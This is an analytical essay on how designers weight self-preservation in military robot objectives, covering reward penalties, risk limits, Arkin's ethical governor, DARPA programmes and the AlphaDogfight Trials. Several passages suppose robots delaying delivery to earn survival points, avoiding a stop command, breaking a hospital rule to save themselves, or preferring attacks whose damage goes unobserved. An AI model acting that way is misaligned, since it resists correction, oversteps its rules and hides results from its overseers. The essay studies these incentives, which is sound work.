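A designer might prefer to reward the robot for surviving. Suppose the supply vehicle earns 100 points for the delivery and 2 points for each hour it operates, and powers down when the job is done. It has ten hours until the deadline and faces no danger, and points are not discounted over time. If it could deliver at once, it would score 100. If it waits and delivers just before the deadline, it scores 120. A robot that maximises its score will therefore wait until then, leaving the soldiers without water for ten hours.

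A loss penalty gives the vehicle no reason to delay delivery. The penalty applies only if the vehicle is lost, so when there is no danger, early and late deliveries both score 100. The bonus, by contrast, grows with time, and the vehicle can extend that time by delivering late.

If the robot had no such control, the two would be much more alike. Suppose the vehicle earns 2 points an hour until the deadline or its destruction, even if it finishes its delivery early. It earns 20 points if it survives, however early it delivers. It loses 14 of those points if it is destroyed after three hours, but only 2 if it is destroyed after nine. The bonus then acts as a penalty for destruction that shrinks as the deadline approaches. That may suit a robot that has no use after the deadline, but it is an odd penalty for one that has to work again the next day.

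Awarding the survival bonus until the deadline removes the incentive to delay delivery, as does a penalty of more than 2 points for each hour of delay. Danger can mask this incentive without removing it. If waiting another hour carries more than about a 2% chance of destruction, waiting loses more points on average than it gains, so the vehicle delivers promptly. A team that tested it only under heavy simulated fire would miss the problem until the vehicle operated in safer conditions. A stop command would also end the bonus, which gives the vehicle a reason to avoid one.

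Selmonaj, Szehr and colleagues compared bonuses with penalties in training aircraft to escape. Their basic version deducted 2 points for getting shot down, 2 for shooting down a friend and 5 for leaving the area, and gave no points for staying alive. A second version added 0.1 points for every step spent more than 13 km from the enemy and deducted 0.1 for every step within 6 km. A third gave the bonus only if the aircraft was also flying at high speed. The aircraft trained with penalties alone survived slightly longer than the others, and those rewarded for speed flew out of the area more often.

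The researchers think the bonuses weakened the penalty, because an aircraft could collect enough points to finish with a positive total even after being shot down. An episode lasted up to 300 steps, and the bonus for 20 steps at a safe distance was enough to offset the penalty for being shot down once. But this explanation is incomplete. A learning program is trained to get the highest total, whether or not it is positive, and an aircraft that is shot down stops collecting points, so the bonus should have strengthened the incentive to survive. A more likely cause, at least for the third version, is that the aircraft learned to fly fast and far away, which is a different skill from surviving inside a limited area. Because the bonus rewarded distance, the experiment is only indirect evidence about rewarding a robot for each hour of operation.

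The missile penalty in the paper by Li and colleagues has the opposite problem. An aircraft is penalized for each step it spends in danger, and the penalties stop when the missile hits. On its own, this would give the aircraft a reason to be hit sooner. The penalty for defeat is so much larger that this probably makes no difference in that paper, but it could in a specification that penalized danger heavily and defeat lightly.

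### A limit on the probability of loss

With a limit, the planner chooses the best delivery plan among those that keep the chance of losing the vehicle below a set figure. A 10% limit rules out the direct route, so the supply vehicle takes the long one. At 25% it takes the direct route, and at 1% it turns back. Many people will find it easier to agree on "no more than one chance in ten" than on an L of 700.

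For a load worth 100, the 10% limit leads to the same choice as any penalty between 133 and 1,200. For a load worth 200, the range is 267 to 2,400. The limit therefore acts like a survival weight that rises with the value of the cargo. A commander sending urgent ammunition would want the opposite. Below the limit, the vehicle gives survival no weight. With a 25% limit, it takes the direct route even for a load worth one point, accepting an extra 15% chance of destruction to gain a fifth of a point.

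The specification also has to state what period the risk limit covers. A vehicle that runs a 5% risk on every trip has about a 64% chance of destruction within 20 trips. If the software replans ten times during a trip and applies a fresh 10% limit each time, the risk for that trip can reach 65%. If the limit only has to hold on average, the success rate is highest when the software chooses the route at random, with a one-in-three chance of taking the direct route and a two-in-three chance of taking the long one. This keeps the average risk at exactly 10% and raises the success rate from 60% to about 67%, but the random choice would be hard to explain to the crew if the vehicle were lost on the direct route.

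A limit can also rule out every option the robot has. If drones close in behind the vehicle as well, every option, including staying put, may carry more than a 10% risk. The specification then needs a fallback, such as taking the least dangerous option, and in a bad enough ambush that fallback replaces the limit as the rule for survival.

Finally, the robot has only an estimate of the true probability. A planner that compares hundreds of routes and picks the best one under the limit will tend to pick routes whose danger it has underestimated, since those look both quick and safe. The real rate of loss can then exceed the limit even though every plan passed the check. Planning with a penalty is prone to the same error, but a penalty isn't meant to guarantee a maximum rate of loss.

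### Making survival the whole task

Yoshida (2016), in *On Reward Function for Survival*, went further and made the chance of staying alive the entire objective. The paper's main result is a way to turn that objective into an ordinary problem in reinforcement learning, or learning by trial and error.

The chance of surviving many steps is the product of the chances of surviving each one. Reinforcement learning adds rewards up and doesn't multiply them, but logarithms turn products into sums. Yoshida therefore sets the reward at each step to

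reward = log(probability of being alive at the next step)

A 100% chance of survival scores 0, a 99% chance scores about −0.01, and a 50% chance scores about −0.69. The score falls without limit as the chance approaches zero.

Yoshida tested this in a world of nine squares, with a simulated agent whose battery lost 1% per step. One object was food, which recharged the battery, and another was poison, which halved the agent's chance of surviving each step. The agent didn't know in advance which was which. Its chance of survival was highest with the battery at 60% and fell above or below that. An agent choosing at random could not last longer than 25 steps. The trained agent lived much longer, kept its battery near 60% and learned to leave the poison alone, though its reward had no term for food.

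Yoshida wants to maximise the probability of survival, but the sum of the logarithms gives only a lower bound on the logarithm of that probability, and the two can rank plans differently. Suppose one plan has an even chance of leading to a perfectly safe road and an even chance of leading to a road with 1% survival, so the robot survives about half the time. A second plan always gives it a 20% chance. The average logarithm is −2.3 for the first plan and −1.6 for the second, so the second plan earns the higher reward even though it destroys the robot more often. This problem might not show up in the experiment's tiny world.

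A supply vehicle with Yoshida's reward alone would never leave the depot. A designer could make it useful by adding the logarithm, with a weight, to the value of the delivery. If each trip is treated as one step, the vehicle switches from the direct to the long route at a weight of about 116 and turns back at about 1,170, close to the 133 and 1,200 for the ordinary penalty. The two encodings are almost the same for small risks but diverge when destruction is nearly certain, because the logarithmic penalty then grows without limit. No cargo would be valuable enough for such a vehicle to accept certain destruction, which would make the encoding useless for an aircraft that may have to put itself between a missile and a pilot.

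### A risk score that triggers protective behaviour

The fourth encoding leaves the mission objective unchanged. The software monitors signs of danger, combines them into a score, and switches to a protective behaviour when the score passes a threshold. *Risk-based Triggering of Bio-inspired Self-Preservation to Protect Robots from Threats* (Chiu, Araiza-Illan and Eder, 2017) describes an early design of this kind, built at the University of Bristol and tested only in simulation. The robot is a civilian delivery rover, and the danger is a drone trying to steal from it or damage it.

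The rover's score has four parts with equal weights:

total risk = 0.25 × distance risk + 0.25 × sound risk + 0.25 × speed risk + 0.25 × battery risk

The first three are meant to rise as the drone closes in, and the last is meant to rise as the battery runs down. The rover flees when the total reaches a first threshold, flees in a zigzag at a second and heads for a refuge at a third. Fleeing means driving towards the delivery point at twice the normal speed.

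The parts of the score are weighted equally, but three-quarters of it depends on one measurement, the drone's distance, because the simulation also calculates the drone's sound and speed from that distance. On a real rover, a single faulty distance sensor could corrupt most of the score.

The printed thresholds don't fit the formula either. Each part is supposed to run from 0 to 1, so the total can't exceed 1, yet the thresholds are 0.2 for fleeing, 30 for zigzagging and 40 for hiding. The rover did zigzag and hide in some runs, so the software must have used a different scale from the one described. As printed, the formula for how fast the danger is rising gives a steady, slow approach a higher value than a steady, fast one. This may be a misprint, but if the code did the same, it would help explain scores in the tens.

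Chiu and colleagues generated 150 sets of starting positions and ran each with three versions of the rover: one with all the protective behaviours, one that could only flee, and one with no protection. They ran all of these against two kinds of drone, one that never gave up and one that left before its battery ran out.

| Drone | Rover's protection | Delivered | Captured | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
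| Persistent | All behaviours | 116 | 32 | 2 |
| Persistent | Fleeing only | 138 | 12 | 0 |
| Persistent | None | 138 | 11 | 1 |
| Cautious | All behaviours | 143 | 6 | 1 |
| Cautious | Fleeing only | 145 | 2 | 3 |
| Cautious | None | 145 | 5 | 0 |

Self-preservation never increased the number of deliveries. Against the persistent drone, the full set of behaviours nearly tripled captures. It saved 8 of the 11 rovers that the drone had caught without protection, but lost 29 of the 138 that would otherwise have delivered. Fleeing alone saved 6 and lost 7. Its best result was against the cautious drone, where captures fell from 5 to 2, but that difference is too small to support a strong conclusion.

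Chiu and colleagues are more positive about their design, partly because they also count it as a success when the rover ends up further from the drone. Both protected versions did so in most runs against the persistent drone. Distance might be worth something in itself for a robot under fire, but it's hard to see what the owner of a delivery rover gains from it if the rover ends up with no more deliveries.

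The researchers saw two reasons for the extra captures. The route to the refuge sometimes led towards the drone, and the rover sometimes wavered. The risk fell as the rover moved towards the refuge, so it turned back to the delivery. The risk then rose and it turned round again, while the drone caught up. The first fault occurs because the trigger depends only on the current danger, not on whether the protective behaviour would help. The supply vehicle's penalty calculation takes this into account by comparing the expected result of each option.

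Wavering is easier to fix. A designer can set a lower threshold for leaving the refuge than for seeking it, or make the rover stick with a choice for a minimum time. Liu and colleagues use the second method for a related problem in their simulated aircraft, which can change tactical roles only at fixed intervals. But a robot that has made a bad choice will also stick with it for longer.

Fu and Yang avoid fixed thresholds. Their reconnaissance drone must reach a target without being detected by enemy drones, and carries three trained policies. One takes the shortest route and ignores threats, another balances progress against detection, and a third breaks away once several enemies have locked on. At each step, every policy estimates how much better each action is than the policy's average, and the drone takes the action with the highest estimate. The system reached the target in 88% of test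 runs, against 64% for a standard single policy, though part of the gain came from a module that predicts where the enemy will fly. The percentages may be unreliable, because the paper reports 50 runs per method, which can't produce the 69% and 77% it gives for two of the comparison methods. A run also counts as a success if the drone gets within a kilometre of the target, so the test doesn't measure whether it gets home.

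This arrangement moves the survival weight into the relative scale of the policies' rewards, where it is harder to find. Each policy learned from its own mix of rewards, so their estimates are comparable only if those rewards are on the same scale. If a designer multiplied all the breakaway policy's rewards by ten, the policy would still rank its actions in the same order, but its estimates would be ten times larger, and it would take control of the drone far more often.

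## Ranking survival against the mission, the law and orders

A supply vehicle must obey the law and follow orders as well as weigh its own survival against its cargo's. This makes the problem harder, because the designer must decide how to combine laws and orders with survival. The designer can give each goal a numerical weight and have the robot add up each option's weighted scores. Alternatively, the designer can rank the goals strictly, so that the robot compares its options on the top goal and considers the next goal only to break a tie.

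### How a rule becomes a price

Suppose drones catch an ammunition carrier on an open road beside a hospital. If it stays on the road, it has a 50% chance of destruction. If it hides in the hospital yard, the drone pilots will hold off, and the chance falls to zero. The carrier's rules forbid using a hospital for cover, and the designer has written this into the objective as a cost of 500 points. Losing the carrier costs 1,200. The expected costs are:

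- staying on the road: 0.5 × 1,200 = 600
- hiding in the yard: 500 + 0 × 1,200 = 500

Breaking the rule avoids 600 points of expected loss and incurs a penalty of 500, so the carrier drives into the yard without any malfunction. The requirement prohibited entering the yard, but the code only penalizes it, and the penalty was too low to prevent it.

With these numbers, the carrier scores higher by breaking the rule whenever that cuts the chance of loss by more than about 42 percentage points. A penalty above 1,200 would stop it from ever breaking the rule just to save itself. But if the cargo is worth 1,000 points and would burn with the vehicle, the penalty has to exceed 2,200 to rule out a breach in every case. Raising the survival weight also raises the penalty needed. An officer who doubles the weight because replacements have run out therefore makes the carrier more likely to break the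 law, perhaps without knowing that the legal penalty is part of the same sum.

An enormous penalty for entering the hospital yard, say a million points, would keep the carrier from ever hiding there on purpose, but it could also keep the carrier from setting out at all. Suppose that on the road past the hospital there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a navigation error will take it through the gate. The expected penalty is then 1,000 points, as much as the cargo is worth, so the carrier gains nothing by setting out.

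### How a strict order stops the robot from working

A strict ranking has the same weakness in a more extreme form. In the next example, avoiding harm to civilians ranks first, the delivery second and the vehicle's survival last.

| Option | Chance of harming a civilian | Chance of delivery | Chance of losing the vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main road | 10 in a million | 95% | 2% |
| Back road | 9 in a million | 60% | 30% |
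| Stay at the depot | 0 | 0% | 0% |

The robot stays at the depot, because any movement carries some risk to civilians. If it has to leave, it takes the back road, where it is much less likely to deliver and 15 times as likely to be lost, to avoid a one-in-a-million chance of harm. No robot can estimate danger that precisely, so its choice of road would in practice depend on errors in the estimate. Two estimated probabilities are also almost never exactly equal, so a survival value at the bottom of the ranking would hardly ever affect the robot's choice.

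A designer can avoid this by treating any risk to civilians below, say, 1 in 10,000 as zero. Both roads then tie on the first goal, and the robot takes the main road. But a fleet that makes 10,000 trips at that limit would harm about one civilian on average, so someone has to justify the tolerance just as they would a weight.

It also helps to separate what the robot does on purpose from what might happen by accident. A planner can rule out deliberately driving into a hospital yard without estimating any probability, but it has to limit or weigh the chance of straying in. The laws of war similarly combine an absolute prohibition, the rule of distinction, with a weighing test, the rule of proportionality.

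The most workable arrangement probably combines strict constraints with weighted goals. The robot first rules out prohibited acts, then acts that its orders exclude, then acts that are too risky for bystanders. It chooses among the remaining acts by weighing survival against the mission. This doesn't settle how the robot should treat a stop command, which both survival and the mission can give it a reason to avoid.

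Sometimes every available plan breaks a rule. In his chapter for UNODA, Arkin describes British research on uncrewed civilian aircraft in which the software picks the most ethical plan available, for example when fuel is low or another aircraft behaves erratically. The robot then still has a plan to follow, but somebody has to rank the breaches beforehand. Arkin also describes work in Bristol by Vanderelst and Winfield, who used two small humanoid robots to demonstrate a version of Asimov's laws that includes self-preservation. Their software predicts the consequences of each action and can suggest a better one. So engineers can build a ranking that includes survival, at least for small robots in a laboratory.

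### Arkin's ethical governor

Arkin's own design, the ethical governor, takes the decision to fire out of the sum altogether. He described it to Weng (2017), in *Technical challenges in machine ethics*, as a component bolted on at the end of an existing control system. By the time a proposed shot reaches it, the robot's individual behaviours have already applied ethical limits of their own. The governor then makes the last check:

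1. It looks for prohibitions, drawn from the laws of war and the rules of engagement. It refuses if the target is a civilian or has surrendered, if the target lies outside the permitted zone, or if the shot would damage a mosque or church.
2. It looks for an obligation. A human commander must have given the robot a duty to attack this kind of target, because the absence of a prohibition isn't enough.
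3. It estimates the damage to the surroundings and compares this with the target's military importance, which a human has assigned. The weapon must be sufficient for the target and do no more damage around it than necessary.
4. If every check succeeds, it sets a variable that permits firing.

These steps don't use the survival weight. A designer could set it at 1,200 or 12 million, and the governor would permit or block the same shots, which is an advantage over a 500-point penalty. But the governor only checks the use of weapons, so it would never stop the ammunition carrier from hiding in the hospital yard, where it fires nothing. Arkin's chapter mentions an American project that covers this kind of case, in which software for uncrewed undersea vehicles checks a mission for ethical violations and keeps the vehicle out of forbidden regions.

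A second component, the ethical adaptor, deals with harm that the governor failed to prevent. If the robot expects an attack to cause little damage nearby but then finds that it caused a lot, the adaptor uses a simple model of guilt to make the robot less likely to release the weapon again in similar circumstances. If the harm continues, the robot eventually stops attacking. Arkin otherwise kept learning out of the military design because he feared that a robot would start to generalise about whom it may target.

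The adaptor can therefore take away a robot's means of defending itself, which is right if law ranks above survival. It also depends on the robot assessing damage without bias. If a planner learned that damage reports led to losing its weapons, it might prefer attacks whose results it couldn't observe. This problem doesn't seem to have been raised in Arkin's project, and a designer could avoid it by having someone else assess the damage.

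In his final report to the US Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment*, Arkin (2009) reports that his team ran the governor on a simulated fixed-wing drone in their own mission software, made a proof-of-concept version of the guilt model, and built a prototype adviser that tells operators before a mission what they will be responsible for. Arkin told Weng that the system was never meant for the field and that others could do the job differently. His evidence shows that the parts can work together in scenarios his team designed, but it is far from showing that they would work in urban combat.

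The same project ran an online survey on how a robot should rank the law against its orders. In it, 59% of respondents said an autonomous robot should have the right to refuse an order it finds unethical, although American respondents were less willing to allow this. The typical respondent was a man in his 20s or 30s who liked technology, so the figure is weak evidence of what the public thinks. It also doesn't separate refusals to fire from refusals to stop, although wrongly refusing to fire usually does less harm.

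### What the governor can't see

The governor relies on other software to identify civilians. If that software labels 2% of civilians as fighters, the governor can apply its rule against shooting civilians perfectly and still permit fire on that 2%. Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and prominent critic of autonomous weapons, argued that robots lacked the sensing ability to tell civilians from fighters and a definition of "civilian" precise enough to program. He also thought they lacked the common sense to handle cases the definition didn't fit.

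Human Rights Watch made a similar criticism in *Losing Humanity*, using the hypothetical example of a frightened mother running after two children who are playing with toy guns near a soldier. The soldier could recognise her fear and understand the game, while a robot might see only two armed people and a third running towards it. Better cameras would help the robot recognise the toy guns, but it would also have to understand why the mother is running.

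Arkin concedes much of this. He writes in his chapter that ethics is hard to build into a machine because the rules are abstract, their conditions are imprecise, and they often conflict. His remedy is to limit what the robots are used for. He told Weng that they belong in high-intensity fighting between states and in tasks such as clearing a building or countering snipers, not in counter-insurgency, where fighters and civilians mix. This limit makes the governor more credible, but it also rules out many of the situations, such as a checkpoint in an occupied town, where a robot that has no drive to protect itself might do the most good.

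### Matching the robot to a person

Even with filters, someone must choose how much weight the robot gives to survival, and officers may disagree about it without any of them being wrong. DARPA, the US military's research agency, announced a programme called In the Moment to measure how well algorithms align with trusted human decision-makers where no agreed right answer exists (DARPA, 2022). *DARPA’s In the Moment (ITM) Program* (Turek, 2024) describes algorithms for battlefield triage that share the "key decision-making attributes" of trusted people. To apply this to a supply robot, developers would find a commander whose judgement people trust, measure how much risk that commander accepts, and have the robot accept about the same.

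*Language Models are Alignable Decision-Makers* (Hu, Ray and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment that tested four language models on 62 written triage scenarios. Cognitive scientists wrote the scenarios and labelled each choice as high or low on one of six attributes, including fairness, sticking to protocol and risk aversion. The models answered first with no guidance, then with a prompt that defined the attribute and described someone high or low in it. In a third version, each model answered five times with the target prompt and five times with the opposite prompt. Each answer counted for the chosen option under the target prompt and against it under the opposite prompt.

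| Model and method | Matched "high" target | Matched "low" target | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, no guidance | 49.4% | 50.6% | 43.8 |
| Llama 2 13B, prompt | 79.6% | 76.1% | 74.7 |
| Llama 2 13B, prompt and vote | 83.0% | 86.4% | 84.3 |
| Falcon 7B, no guidance | 60.6% | 39.4% | 41.3 |
| Falcon 7B, prompt and vote | 46.5% | 48.9% | 42.4 |

The larger Llama model was easy to steer, while Falcon barely responded. The targets were labels that the scenario writers had chosen to be obvious, and the experiment didn't match a model to any actual person. The result therefore shows that a model can act out a described trait, which is easier than copying a particular commander.

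Risk aversion, the attribute closest to a survival weight, had only eight scenarios and was among the harder attributes to match. One scenario also shows that the trait can be interpreted in more than one way. A medic with an inexperienced assistant faces six casualties. The two can treat all six together, giving each a moderate chance of survival, or the medic can give three a high chance and leave three with a low one. Hu and colleagues label the second choice as risk-averse. If the moderate chance is 50%, the high chance 90% and the low chance 10%, both plans save three people on average, but the number of survivors varies less under the second, so that plan is risk-averse about the total. A medic who dreads abandoning any patient would choose the first plan and could also call it cautious.

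The same ambiguity would arise with a robot. A commander may be cautious about failing to deliver, losing vehicles or endangering bystanders, and a single score for risk aversion doesn't distinguish between them. A robot matched to a commander who is careful with soldiers' lives might mainly protect itself.

### What followed in 2025 and 2026

*ALIGN* (Ravichandran, Joy and colleagues, 2025) ran the triage scenarios on newer models. Prompting alone raised average accuracy across the six attributes from about 50% to between 66% and 75%. On risk aversion, a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters reached 87.5%, a Llama model more than twice its size reached 62.5%, and a small Llama model stayed at 50%. Each model answered the eight risk-aversion scenarios twice, once with a high target and once with a low one, so the gap between 87.5% and 62.5% is four answers out of 16, which is too small to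 show which model would make the better cautious commander.

Both studies let the language model make the choice. In *Steerable Pluralism* (Adams, Hu and colleagues, 2025), the model only scores every option on every attribute, and ordinary arithmetic picks the option whose scores lie closest to a target profile. An inspector can then see whether a bad choice came from a bad score or a bad target. The paper tested this method on moral questions and chatbot answers, where it beat the methods it was compared with.

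Like the 500-point penalty, this calculation lets the robot trade lawfulness for other goals. Suppose its target is 1 for obeying the law, 1 for completing the mission and 0.5 for protecting itself. One option scores 0.6 for lawfulness, 1 for the mission and 0.5 for self-protection, so it lies 0.4 from the target. Another scores 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so it lies 0.5 away. The robot picks the first, less lawful option because a shortfall in lawfulness counts the same as a shortfall in the mission. Adams and colleagues note that a designer could weight the attributes differently, but the robot should exclude any option that breaks the law before it calculates distances.

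Kitware, the software company whose researchers worked on all these studies, has since moved to defending computer networks. The second phase of In the Moment began in April 2025, according to Kitware's *Ethical, Explainable AI in Action*, and has to balance several attributes at once. Mujtaba, Ravichandran and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment of Autonomous Cyber Defense Agents via Adaptive Policy Shaping*, trained a defender in a simulated network by trial and error, then added a second policy that favours human priorities such as keeping data confidential and services running. They mix the two:

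chance of an action = (1 − α) × chance under the trained policy + α × chance under the priorities policy

At α = 0 the defender follows only the trained policy, and at α = 1 it follows only the priorities policy. Operators can change α without retraining, and an adaptive version adjusts it during an attack. Mujtaba and colleagues report that this method improved alignment while preserving most of the defender's performance on networks of 16 to 61 machines. Building the priorities into the training reward failed on the larger networks.

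A supply robot could use such a dial to give its own survival more weight when replacements run short. But the dial would be a poor way to enforce the law. If the trained policy chooses a forbidden action 40% of the time and the priorities policy never does, the mixture at α = 0.75 still chooses it 10% of the time. Only setting α = 1 or adding a separate filter rules out the forbidden action.

It is also uncertain whether matching attributes makes people trust a system. DARPA (2025) was still looking for research on which attributes predict trust. The programme aims to raise a trust figure from 60% to 85%, but Kitware describes that figure in two ways. Kitware's *Building AI That Humans Can Trust* (2026) describes it as the share of human decisions that people delegate to the AI, while the company's other account describes it as a preference for aligned systems over baseline ones. Someone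 can prefer the aligned system without wanting to delegate the decision to either.

### What ASIMOV set out to measure

A second DARPA programme, ASIMOV, concerns autonomous weapons directly. Its seven contractors were to develop benchmarks for how ethically difficult a military situation is and how ready a given system is to handle it. DARPA (2024) said the programme would not build weapons or their algorithms. Its manager, T. J. Klausutis, said, "We don’t know if what we’re trying to do is even possible". Dennis, Quan and Slavkovik surveyed existing tests of machine ethics and found them fragmented and without agreed standards, which gives some reason for his caution.

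*Towards Reliably Ethical Autonomous Weapon Systems*, a DARPA-funded paper by Arkin, Wagner and colleagues, proposes a readiness score made up of a number and an optional letter. The number rates legality, where 0 means the planned use is illegal, 1 means it meets the legal minimum, and higher numbers mean it exceeds that minimum. The letter records ethical abilities beyond what the law requires. Because the two parts are separate, good marks for honour can't offset an illegal use, as they could in a single total. The scoring system is still under development.

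Neither part gives survival a score, but the letter A is relevant to it. It stands for double intention, Michael Walzer's principle that a fighter must actively try to reduce harm to civilians and accept the sacrifices this requires, which for a soldier include personal danger. A robot with a large survival weight would avoid that danger and should fail to earn the letter, so a test for double intention could expose a weight that is too high. The paper also discusses child soldiers, whom a soldier may lawfully shoot in self-defence but might try to avoid shooting. Self-defence is an even weaker excuse for a robot to shoot them.

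### Whether trust requires values

Heather Roff and David Danks argued in *Trust but Verify*, a 2018 article, that soldiers need more than a test score to trust such a weapon when they fight beside it. Soldiers trust a rifle because it does the same thing every time. Roff and Danks think this kind of trust can't extend to a truly autonomous weapon, because its surroundings keep changing in war and its behaviour won't be predictable enough. Soldiers would need something closer to the trust they have in each other, which rests on knowing a comrade's values, beliefs and dispositions. A soldier who knows that a comrade won't abandon the wounded can predict what that comrade will do in a village neither of them has seen. In their view, soldiers have no chance to get to know a machine like this because of the way armed forces buy, train with and deploy weapons.

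If they are right, the survival value is one of the first things the people working with a robot should know. Someone waiting for ammunition wants to know when the robot carrying it will turn back, and someone sheltering behind an armed robot wants to know whether it will stay.

One reply is that commanders can give the weapon less to decide, as Arkin's narrow missions do. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025), a theoretical paper not written in response to Roff and Danks, supports part of this. It proves that someone willing to hand over any decision at all to an agent needs the agent's values to be almost identical to their own. A commander who sends a carrier down one road with one load hands over far less, and may need only a good record of how it behaves on similar roads. Narrowing the mission works well for an unarmed carrier, but less well for an armed robot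 that loses contact in a town, because the robot can face situations that the mission its commander approved didn't cover.

Soldiers may also be able to know a robot's dispositions even if it has no values in any deep sense. A unit could get a short list of the points at which its carrier robot changes course. For example, the robot might take the main road until the risk of loss passes 20%, and turn back above 60% unless the load is urgent. Soldiers with such a list would know more about the carrier than most soldiers know about a new comrade. The designer can calculate the list for a robot with a written planner, but if the robot learned by trial and error, somebody has to watch what it does and write the list from that.

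## What trained combat agents did with the price they were given

Watching a trained robot is informative only if it faces the dangers it will meet in service. In 2020 DARPA ran the AlphaDogfight Trials, a public contest between programs that flew simulated fighter aircraft. The winner flew straight at its opponents, sometimes passing within 100 feet of them. The press attributed this to a missing survival instinct. The published rewards and rules suggest that the simulation left out a danger, an omission that no weight placed on survival in the reward could have corrected.

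### The contest

DARPA wanted to find out whether a program could learn dogfighting (close-range air combat) before trying one in a real aircraft. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory built the simulator, supplied practice opponents and hosted the final in August 2020. The eight entrants ranged from large defence contractors to a four-person firm, according to DARPA's *AlphaDogfight Trials Foreshadow Future of Human-Machine Symbiosis* (2020). Each built an agent, a program that flew a simulated F-16.

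*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide et al., 2023), by Lockheed Martin's team, describes the rules of the trials and the team's own method. Each agent received its opponent's position, speed and remaining health without sensor error. An aircraft did damage automatically whenever its opponent was inside a narrow cone in front of its nose, between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second rose steadily from zero at 3,000 feet to its maximum at 500 feet. An aircraft lost if its health ran out or if it dropped below 1,000 feet. A fight still undecided after 300 seconds was a draw.

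Heron Systems, a small Maryland company, beat Lockheed in the final by 16 kills to 4. Its agent then beat an F-16 instructor, call sign Banger, 5–0. Banger flew with a virtual-reality headset. He lasted a while only in the fifth fight, when he manoeuvred hard to avoid the early head-on passes. DeMay and colleagues count the result as proof that a program can beat an expert, but they call the simulation's perfect information unrealistic.

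### Why the agents flew at each other

The scoring favoured getting close. If an aircraft keeps its nose on an opponent while the distance between them shrinks at a steady rate, it gives up about 23% of the damage it could have done by breaking off at 800 feet instead of 500, whatever the closing speed.

Lockheed's agent seems to have made that trade-off. Pope and colleagues report that it stopped attacking within about 800 feet to prepare for the next pass, while Heron's agent kept attacking. In the final, Lockheed's agent scored 7% more shots, but from further away, so each did less damage. It was usually shot down in the first exchange, but when it survived, it generally got into the better position.

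Heron's lead developer, Benjamin Bell, had another explanation. He told Aviation Week that Heron's agent adjusted its controls about 10 times a second, while many rivals seemed to adjust theirs 50 times, and that the slower rate steadied its aim. Both differences probably mattered, but nobody seems to have rerun the final with only one of them changed.

Keeping the nose on target that long leaves little time to turn away. If two aircraft close at 1,000 feet per second, an agent still aiming when they are 500 feet apart has half a second before they collide. The Center for Public Integrity, a news organisation, reported that Heron's agent veered off at the last moment, sometimes within 100 feet of a collision.

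Human pilots in training must stay at least 500 feet apart, and they may not take gunshots from more than 135 degrees off the target's tail, which rules out shooting head-on. The distance rule prevents collisions and keeps pilots from flying into a target's wreckage. Colonel Daniel Javorsek, who managed the programme for DARPA, said both aircraft "were violating routinely" these limits in the match against Banger. Banger told Aviation Week that training had nevertheless made him reluctant to fly where he might hit something, and that the agent could exploit this.

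### Whether the agents had a survival value

The Center for Public Integrity wrote that the AI "isn't constrained by self-preservation instincts". This is fair for the reward that came with the simulator, which counted only the damage an agent did to its opponent. Under that reward, survival mattered only because a destroyed aircraft can do no more damage.

But Pope and colleagues at Lockheed added two penalties to that reward when they trained their agent, one for every moment the opponent had a shot and another for flying too low. The penalty for being hit was about as large as the reward for hitting the opponent. In the simplified duel used earlier to compare air-combat papers, an agent with those rewards and penalties would be willing to fight at even odds.

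Lockheed's penalty also encouraged more caution than the contest required. It applied out to about 4,100 feet, although the simulated gun did nothing beyond 3,000. The reward for hitting the opponent, as printed, fades out at about 1,000 feet. At 800 feet it is worth less than 2% of its full value, while the penalty for being hit is still at full strength. An agent trained on those numbers has a good reason to leave at 800 feet, just as it nears the range where hits counted most in the contest.

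Pope and colleagues suspect a different cause. While training two of their policies, they gave both aircraft ten times the normal health so that each fight would contain more shooting to learn from. They think this taught the agent to pass up damage now for a better position later, because a simulated aircraft could survive an exchange that would have destroyed it in the final. This explanation is compatible with the fading reward. Either way, a change made to help training altered how the agent treated danger, without any change to the penalty for being hit. DeMay and colleagues warn that rewards added to speed up learning often encourage unintended behaviour.

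Heron doesn't seem to have published its rewards, so the press claim about its agent can't be checked directly. The agent was good at staying alive under the contest's rules. It killed 213 computer opponents and died 16 times, so it survived 93% of the fights that ended in a kill. An agent can get such a record by avoiding fire or by killing quickly, so the record doesn't show that Heron penalised being hit.

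### Whether collision cost anything

Those rules probably didn't include collision. Pope and colleagues list lost health, low altitude and the time limit as the ways a fight could end. Aviation Week reports that the simulation had no protective "bubble" around each aircraft. Neither source says outright that two aircraft could fly through each other, but nothing in the published rules would have stopped them.

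Lockheed penalised one of its policies, which tried to settle behind the opponent, for getting too close. The penalty applied only when chasing from behind, to stop the aircraft from overshooting and losing its position. (The printed formula penalises distances above 800 feet instead of below, presumably a misprint.) The two policies that attacked head-on had no such penalty.

An F-16 can be lost in several ways that the contest treated very differently:

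| Danger to a real F-16 | Consequence in the contest | Penalty in Lockheed's training |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy gunfire | Loss when health reached zero | In every policy |
| Flying too low | Loss below 1,000 feet | In every policy |
| Collision | None listed | In one policy, when chasing from behind |
| Wreckage from a close kill | None listed | None |
| Overloading the airframe | None | None |

The last row is based on comments by Lieutenant Colonel Ryan Hefron, a later DARPA programme manager. *First AI Dogfights Focus on Safety, Building for CCA Applications*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, quotes him as saying that the simulations had no rules on how "not to break the airplane". The contest also counted a win the same whether the winner was undamaged or barely flying. Heron's aircraft often finished its fights against Lockheed with little health left, and a real aircraft in that state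 might not get home.

A larger survival weight wouldn't have kept the agents apart. An agent trained by trial and error learns to avoid a danger because the danger sometimes destroys it or lowers its score. If a collision does neither, the agent has no reason to keep its distance, whether the penalty for being destroyed is 200 points or 200,000. A higher penalty for being hit might even have encouraged close passes, because the opponent's gun stopped working inside 500 feet and collisions in the simulator were harmless.

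The supply vehicle from the earlier examples could have the same fault. If its simulator contains drones but no mines, it will learn to leave the road and drive across open fields whenever a drone appears, whatever value its designer assigns to the vehicle. It would be doing what its training rewarded, but the simulator would have left out mines, one of the main things that destroy supply vehicles. This differs from goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system pursues a different goal from the intended one.

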